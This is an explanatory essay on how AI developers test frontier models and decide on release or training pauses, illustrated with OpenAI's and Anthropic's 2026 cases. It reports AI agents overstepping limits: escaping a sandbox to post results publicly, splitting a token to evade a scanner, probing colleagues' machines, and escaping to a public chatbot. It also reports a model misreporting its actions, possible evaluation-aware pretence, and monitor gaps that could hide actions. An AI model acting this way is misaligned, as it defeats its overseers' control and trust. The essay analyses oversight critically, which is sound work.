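Dangerous-capability tests measure what the model could do in the wrong hands or if its safeguards failed. A high score makes release harder. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, treats a single round of these tests as a lower bound on the model's abilities. Better tools or prompts may bring out more ability later, so a low score doesn't prove that the model is harmless.

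Alignment tests measure whether the model follows its instructions when it has a chance to break them. In a honeypot test, for example, researchers give the model access to a forbidden shortcut and record whether the model uses it.

Safeguard tests measure how well the protections around a model withstand attack. Testers try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They also stage misbehaviour to see whether the monitors catch it.

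Outside testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, can run any of these tests. They may try things the developer hasn't prepared for, and they have less reason to want the model to pass.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases release decisions on two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI can't release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, recommends the safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

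The governance framework adds two of the five parts of a sound review. Before testing, staff set the scores that would indicate a model may have reached a higher risk tier. If the company accepts the remaining risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. But OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, not the scores alone. This lets experts correct for a flawed test but also leaves room to explain away an inconvenient result.

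According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research in isolated environments to practical work by employees, and another before public release. During research, when staff know least about the model's alignment, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gains access to more systems, alignment and controls built into the product become more important. The company says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions to move a model to the next stage and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so it isn't clear which decisions must go to either body.

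These arrangements are still changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe planned protections, and Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the risks from its models. Anthropic also dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A decision to pause therefore depends partly on how advanced other companies' models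 are, which Anthropic can't measure by testing its own model.

### A long-running model withdrawn and restored

Three OpenAI decisions in 2026 show how such rules work in practice. The first concerned a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which some employees were using under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes misbehaviour that the company's existing evaluations had not covered.

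In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them to GitHub, which is public. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using a login token. The model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces at runtime, so the scanner never detected the whole token.

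OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new evaluations, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. Because each step may look acceptable by itself, OpenAI also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited internal access.

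This is reasonable evidence for a small, monitored restart but would be weak evidence for a wide release. OpenAI designed the safeguards after studying these failures and published no detection rate. Its low severity ratings for the example misses are also debatable. In one, the model connected to other machines and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees, without good reason. In another, it ran a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. A reviewer who graded the attempt instead of the damage might have rated both as more severe.

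OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access. It published this account on 20 July, the day after the alert that led it to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face. That attack began in evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors, so the good results since restoring access were little evidence about what was happening in those evaluations.

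### GPT-6 Astra released with restrictions

A dangerous-capability test prompted the extra scrutiny of GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

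OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further tests that led the company to confirm this on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit known flaws. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

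The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if its safeguards are strong enough. The company relied on several results:

- Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.
- In honeypot tests based on the hardest tasks from the July evaluation, Sol tried to reach forbidden systems 56% of the time. Astra never tried.
- When an automatic reviewer rejected one of its actions, Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.
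- OpenAI would monitor the public version's reasoning and actions and could stop a task automatically.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but offered its most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers at first. It planned to use a programme called Daybreak Blue to extend them to more people doing defensive work. This restriction reduces the risk from malicious users, but not the risk that Astra will misbehave while doing ordinary work. OpenAI relied on the model's alignment and the monitors to address the second risk.

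The refusal rate is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards that may stop a request the model accepts. The perfect honeypot score also has limits, since a score of zero on 100 tests, for example, would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%.

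Evidence from outside the company was less favourable. In simulations, the AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks that tampered with software others rely on, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off, Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. The institute's tests and OpenAI's honeypots put the models in different situations, so both results may be correct. Together they suggest that Astra's good behaviour depends on the situation.

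Transformer, a publication about AI, called Astra's launch irresponsible, arguing that the model was so good at recognising evaluations that it might only be pretending to behave well. It also noted that two OpenAI employees had publicly expressed concern. The essay *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects that tests on everyday tasks can't support broad claims about alignment. OpenAI had disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, but released the model because it judged that the safeguards together were sufficient. Its framework has no separate rule that blocks a release when monitoring becomes less reliable.

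### GPT-6.1 Astra held back

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking with the user, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

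The model had improved in other ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. A more persistent model completes more tasks, but it may also continue when it should stop and ask. In an A/B test that measured only completed tasks, both kinds of persistence could have looked like improvements.

Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. OpenAI has not published the standard or the scores, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same test.

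| | Long-running model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Pause internal use, then restore limited access | Release, with the strongest cybersecurity functions restricted | Shelve the public release |
| Evidence that raised concern | Misbehaviour during monitored use | Critical capability in cybersecurity | More deception and unauthorised action than its predecessor |
| Evidence that decided it | Replays in which the new safeguards missed only cases judged minor | Better refusals, clean honeypot tests and added monitoring | Failure to meet an internal alignment standard |
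| Main gap in the public evidence | Detection rates | How Astra behaves when it doesn't suspect a test | The standard and the scores |

### The training pauses

A model can do damage before release, so developers also need a standard for starting or continuing a training run. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 while it strengthened its protections.

After the July incident, it stopped certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

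The second pause followed the escape of 20 September, in which a model in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) reached a public chatbot. The monitor caught it quickly, but Mint reports that OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI's August rules set a 30-minute limit for the most severe alerts. The company then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

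OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how, before training resumed, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and wrong settings that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses. It said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, which doesn't rule out a harder way.

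OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier AI training three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research published their review of OpenAI's monitoring. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The review covered the monitoring as it stood in July, so the public evidence for the restart comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own tests.

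### One set of results, three decisions

Companies can agree about the evidence and still reach different decisions because they have different rules for incomplete evidence. Suppose a company wants to release a new model that can chat and work as an agent. The figures below are invented.

| Standard | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| p99 TTFT under 2 seconds | 1.8 seconds | Yes |
| Error rate below 0.5% | 0.3% | Yes |
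| Users complete more tasks in an A/B test, and every guardrail stays within its margin | 2 percentage points more (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.8), with all guardrails passed | Yes |
| Unauthorised actions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 agent sessions, with 95% confidence | None in 3,000 simulated sessions | Not shown |
| No unresolved objection from expert testers | 4 of 12 say the agent claims to have finished work that it hasn't | No |
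| Rollback takes less than an hour | 20 minutes in a rehearsal | Yes |

A model that takes an unauthorised action in 1 in 10,000 sessions would still have a 74% chance of producing the same 3,000 clean sessions. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. If the company expects 200,000 agent sessions a day, it can't rule out 200 unauthorised actions a day.

| Rule written in advance | Decision |
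|---|---|
| Release if speed, errors and A/B results pass and no test has found serious harm. Testers only advise. | Ship |
| Limit each function so that the evidence rules out more than five unauthorised actions a day. Restrict any function that testers object to. | Release chat to everyone and the agent for 2% of expected sessions |
| Release only if the model meets every standard. | Delay |

Under the first rule, the company ships because a lack of evidence doesn't count against the model. The rule may be sensible for a writing tool whose mistakes users can easily correct, but it is a poor one for an agent that can delete files or send money.

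Under the second rule, 2% of expected agent sessions is 4,000 a day, so the upper limit is four unauthorised actions a day. The restricted release would also provide the evidence the company lacks, about 30,000 clean sessions, in eight days. If its monitors catch only 90% of unauthorised actions, the company needs about 33,000 sessions, or nine days. Users in those sessions still face some risk, so this rule is suitable only if the possible harm is limited and the company can stop a session quickly.

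Under the third rule, the company has to run another 27,000 simulated sessions before release. It can test the objection by giving the old and new versions tasks that are impossible to finish and counting how often each claims success. Even a model that is safer than the rule requires can fail. A model with a true incident rate of 1 in 20,000 sessions, half the permitted rate, would get through 30,000 sessions without an incident only 22% of the time. A larger test could allow a few incidents and would reject fewer acceptable models, but it would take longer.

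OpenAI's decision on the GPT-4o update in April 2025 resembles the first rule, its restricted release of GPT-6 Astra resembles the second, and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra resembles the third. If a company chooses its rule after seeing the results, people who want to launch can argue for the first and people who are worried can argue for the third, and the evidence can't settle which rule to use.

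### Who should judge

In all three of its 2026 decisions, OpenAI set the standards, ran most of the tests and judged the results. Critics say a company under commercial pressure shouldn't have all three roles. California's lawsuit alleges a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic's weaker pause commitment is further evidence that competition affects safety rules. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

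Developers can reply that they understand their models best. They have the training records, earlier versions of the model and the engineers who built it, and an outsider might need months to learn as much. Delay also denies software defenders a tool that could help them find flaws before attackers do, and a careful company may fall behind a careless one. OpenAI says its autumn pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other companies had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it says was unrelated to any safety incident.

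The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can decide not to release its own product, but the public can't know how many weaker cases the company let through. Developers' knowledge is a strong reason to have them produce the evidence, but a weaker reason to make them the only judges, since they could share that evidence with someone else. A company that pauses alone puts itself at a disadvantage, which is an argument for common rules that would make every company wait under the same conditions.

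Around the beginning of December, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed rules that would require companies to prove they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a set capability limit. At the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

The proposal would measure capability partly by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a limit based on perplexity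 alone, so the proposal also includes other evaluations.

### Outside evaluators, safety cases and audits

In September, Altman promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

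In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

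HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This access matters because some of the most useful evidence about the July incident would have been who knew about the warnings and what they told colleagues. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The evaluators' role is to assess and report, so even with full access they could not block a release.

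Safety cases could give evaluators something more definite to check. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. By November, it said it had introduced safety cases into its own process.

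A safety case breaks a broad conclusion into claims that people can test separately. Apollo, for example, will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward the model for undermining its developers.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The model has not attempted it during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about doing it, monitors would be able to detect that reasoning.

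The fourth claim affects how well supported the others are. If the model can hide its reasoning, the absence of recorded attempts is weaker evidence that it made none. The decline in Astra's monitorability would therefore weaken several parts of the argument at once, which a list of separate test scores might not show.

The law so far leaves most of the judgement to developers. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but doesn't require an independent audit. Under the European Union's code of practice, outside evaluators should test the riskiest models, with exceptions, for example when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, OpenAI and other companies agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls, but the accord is voluntary.
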